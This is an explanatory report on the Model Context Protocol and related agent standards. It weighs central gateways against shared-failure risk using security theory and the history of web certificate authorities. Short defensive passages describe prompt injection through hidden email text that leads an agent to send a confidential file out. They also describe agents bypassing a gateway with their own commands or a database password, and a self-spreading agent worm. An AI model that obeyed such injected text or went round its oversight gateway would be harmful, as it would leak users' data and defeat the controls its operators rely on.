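# Common protocols for AI agent tools: a single point of control and a single point of failure

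## How AI agents connect to tools, and why one protocol came to dominate

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model act on other software, for example by reading files, querying a database or sending an email. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so the agent relies on an integration layer of protocols, libraries and intermediaries to reach tools, data and other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, now dominates that layer, and Anthropic's main competitors have adopted it.

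A tool is a function that the model can request. The application that runs the model first gives it a list of tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. To use one, the model produces a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The application then has the matching code run and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model can then answer the user or request another tool.

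Ordinary software therefore always stands between the model and the database or mailbox. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) treats the application as the security boundary because it can refuse a request before anything happens. An agent's tools also limit what it can do. For example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user has enabled a Drive tool or given credentials to a tool that browses the web or runs code (Stein, *How are AI agents used?*, 2026).

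### From separate connectors to a shared protocol

Early agent developers wrote the connecting code themselves. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* describes how Google Drive, Slack and the design program Figma each needed their own integration. Developers then had to repeat the work for the next AI application. In the history that Gaire and colleagues give, the second phase brought plugin systems such as OpenAI's, which standardised how tools were described but tied developers to one company's models. The third phase is an open protocol that any model can use.

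Engineers call this the M×N problem. If M applications must each reach N tools, and every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write up to M×N connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of M+N implementations. Connecting 5 applications to 20 tools would therefore take up to 100 separate connectors, but only 25 implementations of a shared protocol. Adding another tool would take up to five more connectors without the protocol, or one more implementation with it. Few applications need every tool, so 100 is an upper limit, but the gap widens quickly as the number of applications or tools grows.

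MCP began as one engineer's attempt to escape this problem. In July 2024 David Soria Parra was working on Anthropic's internal developer tools and kept copying text between Claude Desktop, the company's chat application, and a code editor, because neither had the other's features. Soria Parra took the idea of a protocol to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and the two built it. In *The Creators of Model Context Protocol*, an April 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, they acknowledged a large debt to the Language Server Protocol, which had solved the same problem for code editors. Before that protocol, every editor needed separate support for every programming language. The two engineers adopted its general approach and JSON-RPC, a plain format in which one program asks another to run a named function. The podcast's co-host called the component that everything connects to in such designs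 the "God box".

### One tool call, step by step

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that offers tools. The host connects to each server through a separate client, a component it creates inside itself. When Visual Studio Code connects to the error-tracking service Sentry and also to a server for local files, it runs two clients. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), only the host should see the full conversation, and servers should not see one another. Servers can also offer documents and ready-made prompts, but the protocol's creators estimated in 2025 that tools made up at least 95% of integrations.

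A server can be local or remote. A local server runs on the user's machine, where the host starts it as a separate process and exchanges messages with it over "stdio", the standard input and output streams that command-line programs use. A remote server runs elsewhere and receives messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web. According to the Model Context Protocol project's overview, a local server typically serves one client and a remote server many. Developers rarely need to write the messaging code themselves, because they can use a software development kit (SDK), a library that implements the protocol in a given programming language.

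The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Its documentation uses a weather service as an example, and a call to that service works as follows.

The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the list includes a tool named `get_weather`, with a short description and a schema that requires one text input, the location. The reply also sets a time limit that lets the client reuse the list for five minutes. The host combines the lists from all its servers and passes them to the model, so the model reads text written by each server's author before it calls any tool.

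Suppose the user now asks about the weather in New York. The model selects `get_weather` and supplies "New York" as the location. The host intercepts this request and may ask the user to approve it. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, but does not make this compulsory. The client then sends the server a message such as this one:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
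Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Mcp-Name: get_weather
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "id": 2,
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    },
    "arguments": { "location": "New York" },
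    "name": "get_weather"
  }
}
```

The lines above the gap are HTTP headers, and the part in braces is the body. The method and the tool's name appear in both. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) says that intermediaries can route the message by reading only the headers. A server that processes the body must reject the request if the headers and body don't match. Otherwise a sender could show one tool name to the intermediary and another to the server.

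The server looks up the weather and returns a result containing a line of text with the temperature (72°F) and conditions (partly cloudy), and a field indicating that there was no error. The host adds the text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer. If the server had needed more information, such as a username, it would have returned a result marked `input_required`, and the client would have repeated the call with that information included.

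Until July 2026, the client first had to open a session with an `initialize` message, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's preview of the new version. The server then issued a session ID that tied the client to one running copy of the server. Now every request carries its own version and capabilities, so any copy can answer it. This makes large remote services easier to run and lets an intermediary assess each HTTP request without having followed an earlier handshake.

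### Four things that agents can share

Two agents that both "use MCP" may have little else in common. The integration layer has four elements, any of which the agents may or may not share, and a fault spreads differently depending on which element it is in.

The specification is the published text that defines the messages and the rules for handling them. If it omits a necessary check, programs that follow it can all have the same weakness, even if their developers worked independently. Because the specification contains no running code, a correction has no effect until developers implement it. The July 2026 version introduced a minimum of twelve months' notice before the project removes an old feature, which gives developers time to adapt but also keeps the old feature in use for longer.

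SDKs implement the protocol's specification in code. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project updated its four main SDKs, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, on the day it released the new version, while support in a Rust SDK was still in beta. A programming error in the Python SDK affects software built on it, wherever that software runs, but doesn't affect a server built on the Go SDK unless the Go maintainers made the same mistake.

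A registry is a catalogue from which people find and install servers. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched a preview of MCP's official registry in September 2025, but anyone may build a compatible one. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the official registry does not hold the servers' code, and its entries point to packages on older services such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. An attacker who gets a malicious package into a registry can therefore reach its users without any flaw in the specification or the SDKs. Not all users go through the official registry. Stein found in February 2026 that it was about a tenth the size of Smithery, another registry of MCP servers.

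The gateway is an optional intermediary that receives agents' tool calls, checks them against rules, records them and passes them on. An organisation that sends all its agents' calls through one gateway has a common point of control even if its servers come from many developers and share no code.

A developer can write a server directly from the specification, without using an SDK, listing the server in a registry or running it behind a gateway. Such a server would inherit the specification's faults but not those of the other three. A company that installs a server through a registry, built on an official SDK, and reaches it through a commercial gateway depends on all four.

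### Agent2Agent and the rival protocols

MCP connects an agent to tools. A separate protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets one agent hand work to another, including an agent from a different company. In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) explains that the receiving agent publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable description of its skills and of how others must authenticate. The requesting agent reads the card, sends a message, and gets back either an immediate answer or a task, which it can track through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The receiving agent does not have to reveal its reasoning, memory or tools. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that this appeals to companies that want to cooperate without exposing their systems, but makes failures harder to diagnose and responsibility harder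 to assign.

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, that June. It is less well established than MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists more than 150 organisations as backers, but backing a standard takes little commitment, and Rijo found only 5 of 22 AI firms using it in November 2026.

Most of the other contenders have merged, lost ground or settled into a different role. IBM released its Agent Communication Protocol, also for exchanges between agents, in March 2025, and Xiong and colleagues describe its merger into A2A. OpenAI's plugin system remained tied to OpenAI. The most direct alternative to MCP for tools was OpenAPI, an established format for describing web services. By April 2025, more developers had starred MCP than OpenAPI on the code-hosting site GitHub. Stars measure interest rather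 than use, and OpenAPI has many purposes besides agents, so this suggests only where agent developers were heading. A2A became a companion to MCP, and in August 2026 it joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which has held MCP since December 2025.

### Adoption and scale

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, along with SDKs, support for local servers in Claude Desktop, and pre-built servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Its adoption by competitors the following spring was decisive. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Google followed within weeks.

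Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, point to network effects to explain MCP's dominance, because a protocol becomes more useful to adopt as more people use it. Once OpenAI and Google had joined, a toolmaker could write one server and offer it to users of all the leading models. A rival protocol would have had to offer something better while starting with no users. MCP's design also helped, because it deliberately leaves the complicated work to the host so that servers are easy to write. AI coding agents have made them easier still. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% by February 2026.

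The same study gives the most careful count of what developers have built. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub and Smithery. After Stein removed duplicates, projects that no one had starred, and entries that were not servers or did not clearly define their tools, 19,388 servers remained, offering 177,436 tools. Bucknall and colleagues use the unfiltered total, which is nearly four times as large, when they observe that MCP reached in about 15 months as many servers as the internet had connected computers after some two decades. Neither total includes servers that companies have built for internal use and never published.

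Stein also found that tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% to 65% of use, measured by downloads, between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads are concentrated among servers from established companies such as PayPal and Google, which supply under 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of 78 million server downloads.

SDK downloads are far more numerous. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its four main SDKs, and more than a billion total downloads each for the TypeScript and Python SDKs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave a monthly figure of over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year.

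Download counts measure installations, not whether an agent ever called a tool. An automated testing system that sets up a fresh machine many times a day may add a download each time, all for the same developer. Stein notes that the counts also miss copies from private mirrors, cached installations and code taken directly from the source. They miss remote servers too, however busy they are, because users reach them over the web without installing anything. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, and suspects that the data mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Repeated and cached installations can distort the SDK counts as well. Half a billion downloads a month is good evidence that MCP is the common standard, but judging how far a single flaw could spread would require knowing how many systems in service run the same version of the same library.

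A common integration layer could make AI agents safer, because an organisation can set rules, keep records and limit access in one place. But it could also make them less safe, because one flaw or attack in that layer can reach every agent that depends on it.

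## The argument from central control and the argument from shared failure

Suppose a company wants to log every tool call its agents make and cut off any agent that misbehaves. With separate connectors, its developers have to add those functions to each one, and any connector they forget leaves a gap. If every call goes through one gateway, they can add them once. But an attacker who takes over that gateway may be able to reach every tool behind it.

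### A check on every request

The theory behind central control dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Guards and locked doors could not solve the problem, because a user with every right to log in could write a program that subverted the operating system and then read other people's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program may do on its user's behalf.

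The list is in effect a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might try to reach. Each cell holds the permitted actions, such as "read" or "write". The same approach works for AI agents with little change. A company could let its invoicing agent read the customer database and draft emails, but leave the cell for bank transfers empty.

Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

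- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can grant themselves access.
- It must run every time, so that no program can reach anything without a check.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it works correctly in all cases.

Commercial systems of the time fell well short. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off. The operating system did not itself qualify as a reference monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

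An MCP gateway has to pass the same tests. It is well placed to check tool calls, but an agent may be able to bypass it by running its own commands or using a database password it holds. An agent that uses a local server may also be able to bypass the gateway if the gateway handles only network traffic. To make the check unavoidable, the company has to close those routes, for example by giving the database password to the gateway instead of the agent. Keeping the gateway small also matters, because every extra feature makes it harder to verify.

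Even a perfect reference monitor relies on things outside it. Anderson assumed that the system had correctly identified every user, the communication lines were secure and the hardware worked. AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text that a model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose an email contains hidden text telling an agent to send a confidential file to a stranger. If the agent may read files and send email, neither request breaks the gateway's rules.

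*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request. If it stores the result of a check to save time, it must update that result when permissions change. This matters for an agent that makes hundreds of calls in one task, because the user may withdraw a permission halfway through.

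Other principles on the list favour a gateway. Under "least privilege", each program gets only the permissions its task needs. Under "fail-safe defaults", the system refuses anything that nobody has explicitly allowed. A mistake then tends to block a legitimate request, which someone soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions may let an attacker through unseen. Saltzer and Schroeder were more doubtful about relying on records to reveal a break-in, since a clever attacker can erase them. A gateway helps if it keeps its log where the agents cannot change it.

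Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, extend the case for outside controls from a single organisation to the whole internet. Developers try to make agents safe by training the models, but agents from different companies will also have to deal with one another and with banks, shops and other services. They compare agent safety to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. They define "agent infrastructure" as shared protocols and technical systems, outside the agents, that trace actions to the agents or people responsible, shape how agents interact with others, and detect and remedy harm.

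One of its proposals is an "agent channel", a separate route by which agents reach a service. A computer worm for agents might consist of text that hijacks one agent and makes it pass the text to others. If such a worm began to spread, the service could suspend the agent channel while people kept using its website. Another proposal is an "oversight layer", which monitors an agent and lets a person or a trusted program reject its actions. The strongest reason to put such controls in a common layer is that they can work whichever company trained the model, and even if the training has failed.

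Chan and colleagues also point out that these controls differ in how many people must adopt them. An oversight layer is useful to the first company that installs it, although its staff may start to ignore the warnings if there are too many. An agent channel that few agents use will miss many incidents. But once everyone has adopted a common protocol, its faults become hard to remove. Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to exchange the routes they offer, and the original protocol includes no way to verify them. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally brought it down worldwide. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because it brings benefits only after enough of them have switched.

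### One flaw in many systems

The 1975 list also includes "least common mechanism", a principle that counts against a shared gateway. Under this principle, designers should minimise the mechanisms that many users share and all depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a shared mechanism can leak information between users, and that it is harder to satisfy every user that a mechanism is safe than to satisfy a few. They would therefore rather put a new function in a library, which users could replace, than in the core of the operating system, which they could not. Being able to replace a library limits the damage from a mistake only if some users do replace it.

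*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known warning about such dependence. Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer could spread rapidly because each Windows computer was much like the last one they had infected. The report calls this "cascade failure". Backup machines protect against random faults, such as a broken disk, but a second Windows computer has the same security flaws as the first. The report therefore recommends diversifying, and proposes that no operating system should have more than 50% of the installed base in government or in any critical industry.

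The report's publisher, a trade association, had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Their reasoning is not specific to Microsoft, and they said it would apply to any company in a similar position. In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, applied it to MCP in a note written with AI assistance. On this view, a popular MCP library resembles Windows in 2003 because a flaw in it can expose companies that are otherwise unconnected.

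However, Geer and colleagues did not oppose common protocols. They wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and governments to require interoperability based on standards, so that customers could replace one company's product with another's. An open protocol with several independent implementations is close to what they asked for. Their argument is therefore strongest against a single SDK or gateway, and it applies to a shared specification only if the specification itself contains the mistake.

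### How correlation changes the risk

A simple model can separate what sharing changes from what it leaves alone. Suppose that each of N systems has a probability p of failing in a given year, and that ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two systems. If failures are independent, ρ is 0. If the systems always fail or survive together, ρ is 1. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from that average, is:

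Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

This formula comes from counting each system as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Each system then contributes a variance of p(1 − p). Each system also pairs with N − 1 others, which adds N(N − 1) covariance terms of ρp(1 − p) each.

If each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in a year, an average of 10 will fail each year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3, so usually between 4 and 16 companies fail. If the failures are fully correlated, the average is still 10, but all 1,000 companies fail in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. The standard deviation is then about 99. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 32, because every pair of companies adds to the variance and there are about 500,000 pairs.

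Whether this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If every failure costs $1 million regardless of how many others occur, expected harm is proportional to p, so a shared layer is worth having if it is even slightly better defended than separate ones. But a failure may cost more when others happen at the same time, because customers cannot turn to another supplier and the specialists who could repair the damage are busy.

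Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the number of failures. A year with 1,000 failures is then 10,000 times as harmful as a year with 10. For independent systems, the average of the squared number is 109.9, which is the variance of 9.9 plus the squared mean of 100. For a fully shared layer it is 1,000,000 × p. The two are equal when p is about 0.011%, so the shared layer would have to be about 91 times less likely to fail than each separate one. The requirement is much less severe when the correlation is only partial:

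| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation when p = 1% | Average squared number of failures when p = 1% | p at which squared harm matches that of independent systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3 | 110 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 209 | 0.64% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 1,099 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 99 | 10,000 | 0.011% |

The square is an illustrative assumption, and real harm may grow faster or more slowly. But the table suggests that partial separation can be very valuable. Companies may be able to lower the correlation while keeping the common protocol, for example by using different gateways or installing updates at different times.

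An individual company has little reason to do so. Its own chance of failure is p whether or not others fail with it, so it will tend to choose the layer with the lowest p. If all its competitors make the same choice, they create a risk of simultaneous failure that none of them took into account. Geer and colleagues argued that governments may need to intervene where markets don't correct this kind of risk.

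The model also treats p as fixed, although attackers choose their targets. If finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it costs $100,000, and each company broken into is worth $1,000 to the attacker, the attack loses money when every company has different software. But the same exploit could bring in $1 million if 1,000 companies share a vulnerable library. Sharing can therefore raise p by making an attack worthwhile.

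Defenders can spread their costs in the same way. A $100,000 audit of the library would cost each of the 1,000 companies only $100. But while an attacker collects the whole reward from an exploit, a company benefits from an audit even if someone else funds it, so each may wait for the others to pay.

### Replies to the monoculture argument

Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later criticised its reasoning. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) accepts that monocultures are dangerous but argues that computers differ more than the comparison with crops implies. Two machines with the same operating system may have different firewalls, settings and security updates. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or 1% at most. In the model, a shared component does not by itself make ρ equal to 1.

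Schneier also thought that the report had underestimated the cost of diversity. An organisation that runs two operating systems needs people who understand both, and it may be safer with one that experts have locked down. Two systems also provide little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato in South America. They may even give an attacker two ways into the network, since a weakness in either can be enough.

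Bradner (2004) made a similar point about supply. If an organisation divided its machines evenly among operating systems from ten vendors that shared no code, an attack on one system would threaten only about a tenth of the machines. But there were hardly more than three realistic choices, so Bradner called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant".

Counting the available products can overstate the diversity in use. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018), in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, borrow a measure from ecology called the "effective number of species", which is the number of equally common products that would be as diverse as the actual market. If pᵢ is the market share of product i, the measure is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). In June 2013 Windows had 91.5% of desktop computers, Mac 7.2% and Linux 1.3%, which gives an effective number of about 1.4,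 compared with a simple count of 3. Diversity among the 500 fastest supercomputers was even lower, at about 1.3, although the dominant system there was free and open-source, so the right to build alternatives does not ensure that users will build them.

Another reply is that a monoculture can contain its own diversity. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argue that the usual warning oversimplifies and, after considering how attackers would react, conclude that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Automated diversity alters each copy of a program without changing what it does. For example, a computer can place the program's parts at random locations in memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed location fails on most machines. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced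 that it would add code-scrambling diversity to Windows Vista, and Geer felt "total vindication".

This defence keeps the advantages of a single product that experts maintain, but it works only against attacks that depend on the details it scrambles. Rearranging memory does not help if the program works as its designers intended but the design is unsafe, so the defence has limited value against design flaws such as the one researchers disclosed in April 2026 in how MCP's official SDKs launch local servers.

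### Whether separate versions fail separately

The argument for diversity assumes that different programs have different faults. Engineers had already relied on this assumption in N-version programming, a method for making critical software more reliable. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together on one input in a million.

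Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The experimenters then ran every version on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th version.

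Individually, the programs were very good. Six of the 27 never failed, another 17 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases, and the remaining four were correct in more than 99%. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. Even if the 17 had each failed in 0.1% of cases and the four in 1%, independence would have given less than one chance in ten billion of eight failing together anywhere in the million tests.

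Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes when they work on the same hard problem, for instance in handling boundary cases. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the students gave strikingly similar answers. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of misrepresenting it. An experiment with students solving one small problem cannot show how often professionally written programs fail together, but it does show that separately written programs cannot be assumed to fail independently.

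Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that testing cannot easily establish independence in very reliable software either. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 10 billion runs. Checking that figure directly would take tens of billions of runs.

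Studies of existing products are more encouraging. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, a 2014 survey by Baudry and Monperrus, describes research in which off-the-shelf databases and web servers had very few failures in common. In another experiment, several antivirus programs running in parallel detected 98% of 7,220 malicious files. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman cite an analysis of 2,270 vulnerabilities found in 11 operating systems over 18 years, which concluded that combining different systems could greatly improve security. But many of these products came from organisations with their own designs and histories, while developers of MCP software have less freedom to differ because they must all implement the same specification.

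A mix of programs with different faults may still not make a network safer if it has more faults overall. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated attacks on a network whose computers ran various combinations of applications, libraries and operating systems. Diversity did not always make the whole network more secure. The result depended largely on the quality of the alternatives, since replacing some copies of a good program with a worse one can give attackers a way in. The simulations also showed that analysts who assume vulnerabilities are independent overestimate the effort an attack requires.

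The two most effective defences that Chen and colleagues simulated were to reduce vulnerabilities or keep attackers from obtaining exploits, and to block every function call or communication that nobody had explicitly authorised. The second is essentially the reference monitor's rule, applied on each computer. The simulations therefore support strict control, but they support diversity only under certain conditions. They do not show that the control has to be in one shared gateway.

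The timing of software changes may matter as much as the variety of software. In a related simulation, *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (Chen, Cam and Xu, 2021) found that changing the mix of software in response to detected attacks usually worked much better than changing it on a schedule. A common protocol could make such changes easier, because an organisation could replace one server or gateway with another that accepts the same messages, though it would need to have the replacement ready before the attack.

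AI has weakened the old objection that diversity costs too much. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions of a program from one specification, now that each version is cheap. But those versions may not fail independently, because a single model may repeat its characteristic mistakes in all of them. Stein found that most new MCP servers show signs of AI assistance, so servers with different owners may have more in common than their code repositories suggest.

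### Checks that only the endpoints can complete

A third view concerns where to put a protection. In their 1984 paper *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark argued that the communication system between two programs cannot fully provide certain functions on its own, because only the programs at the two ends have the knowledge needed to complete them.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check that each packet arrives intact, but the file may still be damaged while a computer reads it from a disk, holds it in memory or writes it at the other end. To be sure the copy is correct, the receiving computer has to check it against the original, however reliable the network is. The paper describes a case at MIT in which the network checked data on each link between gateways,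 and programmers assumed that this was enough. One faulty gateway was swapping pairs of bytes while it copied data internally, where the link checks could not catch the error. It corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them with old printed listings.

An agent's gateway has similarly incomplete information. It can check that the agent may use a payment tool and that the amount is below a limit, but it usually cannot determine whether the user meant to pay this supplier or whether the supplier has already received the money. The host is better placed to determine the user's intent, because it holds the conversation and can ask the user. The payment server can check its own records to see whether the supplier has been paid. To judge intent, the gateway would need the whole conversation, which MCP normally reserves for the host.

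Saltzer, Reed and Clark acknowledged that incomplete checks in the network can improve performance, for example by catching errors early so that the computers do not have to send a whole file again. Likewise, a gateway is a poor substitute for the checks at either end, but it can stop obvious violations before they reach a server, and it gives an organisation one place to cut off an agent during an attack.

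Endpoint checks can also limit the damage if someone takes over the gateway. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended "separation of privilege", which works like a bank deposit box that needs two keys. If a payment server requires a confirmation that only the user's own device can produce, an attacker who controls only the gateway cannot complete the payment. This works only if the two checks can fail separately. If the device and the server verify confirmations with the same faulty library, one exploit may defeat both.

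## Web encryption: certificate authorities, browsers and a shared library

The web has had a common security layer since the 1990s. Browsers use it to check that they have reached a real bank and not an impostor. A few browser and operating-system makers control which organisations may vouch for websites, and they have repeatedly expelled organisations that put users at risk. But because the layer is shared, a break-in at one Dutch company endangered Gmail users in Iran, and a missing check in one free library exposed a large share of the web's encrypted sites.

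### How a browser decides to trust a site

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP. Encryption alone does not protect a user who has connected to an impostor, so the browser also checks the site's identity. It does this using a certificate, a small signed file that links a domain name, such as google.com, to a public key. The site proves that the certificate is its own by using the matching private key, which it keeps secret.

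Certificate authorities, most of them companies, issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. When a user opens a site, the server sends its certificate, and the browser checks the name, the dates and the authority's signature. The authority usually signs with an intermediate certificate, which is signed with the authority's root certificate. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) explains that the browser accepts the site's certificate only if this chain leads to a root in its root store, a list of trusted roots that comes with the browser or the operating system.

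Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, run root stores. Each has its own rules for admitting and removing authorities, according to *Certificate Root Stores* (2021). Their lists determine the result of a check that browsers make whenever they open a secure connection, although the companies do not stand between the user and the site as a gateway does.

*Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) notes that a root store typically contains hundreds of roots, and that the holder of any one can issue a certificate for any domain. Choosing a careful authority therefore does not protect a bank from a careless one, because browsers would accept a certificate for the bank's domain from either.

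Having many independent certificate authorities adds to the danger, because an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. In the monoculture argument, by contrast, having many independent suppliers limits the damage. In 2011 Mozilla's root store included 54 authorities, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. If each had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. With ten authorities it would be about 10%.

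A certificate authority that discovers a bad certificate can revoke it, but many programs never check. Distributing long lists of revoked certificates takes a lot of bandwidth, and asking the authority about each site reveals which sites a user visits. Browser makers therefore send out their own block lists, which gives them even more control.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and produced the first rogue certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's investigation report. DigiNotar discovered the rogue certificates on 19 July, after someone repaired a routine test that compared its certificates with its office records. It revoked those it could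 find and thought it had contained the intrusion.

It had missed one certificate that was valid for any Google subdomain. In August an attacker used this certificate to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. A browser that relied only on its root store would have accepted the certificate. Chrome rejected it because Google had added an extra check for its own sites, and on 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a support forum.

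Mozilla (2011) released a version of Firefox without DigiNotar's root on 30 August, two days after the forum post but 51 days after the first rogue certificate. It had to remove the whole root because nobody knew how many rogue certificates there were to block. Fox-IT later identified 531, but DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering.

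Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives DigiNotar's failure to report fraudulent certificates as the first reason for removing it. DigiNotar had known about the certificates for six weeks, and some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Another authority, Comodo, had issued bad certificates earlier that year but reported them immediately, and Mozilla did not remove it. This difference in treatment gave other authorities a reason to report their mistakes.

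When Mozilla removed DigiNotar's root, it initially exempted certificates that DigiNotar had issued under a separate government programme. It did this at the Dutch government's request, but the government withdrew its assurances after an audit. On 6 September Mozilla released a second update that explicitly marked DigiNotar's certificates as untrusted. With the root merely deleted, a signature from another authority could have made the certificates valid again.

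Dutch public services suffered most. The government announced that it could not guarantee the security of its own websites and, according to IEEE Spectrum, told citizens to go back to pen and paper. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, just over three weeks after the forum post.

A commenter on Mozilla's announcement objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent site owners would suffer. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to be in Mozilla's products, and that keeping it would put many more people at risk than removing it would harm.

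### Public logs and the removal of Symantec

Symantec was much harder to remove. In January 2015, more than 30% of valid certificates came from Symantec, under brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. Much of the evidence against it came from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Anyone, including a domain's owner, can search the logs for certificates that the owner never requested.

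In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates issued this way. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says that Google then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". A second Symantec audit found another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. In response, Google required Symantec to support logging for all its new certificates from 1 June 2016.

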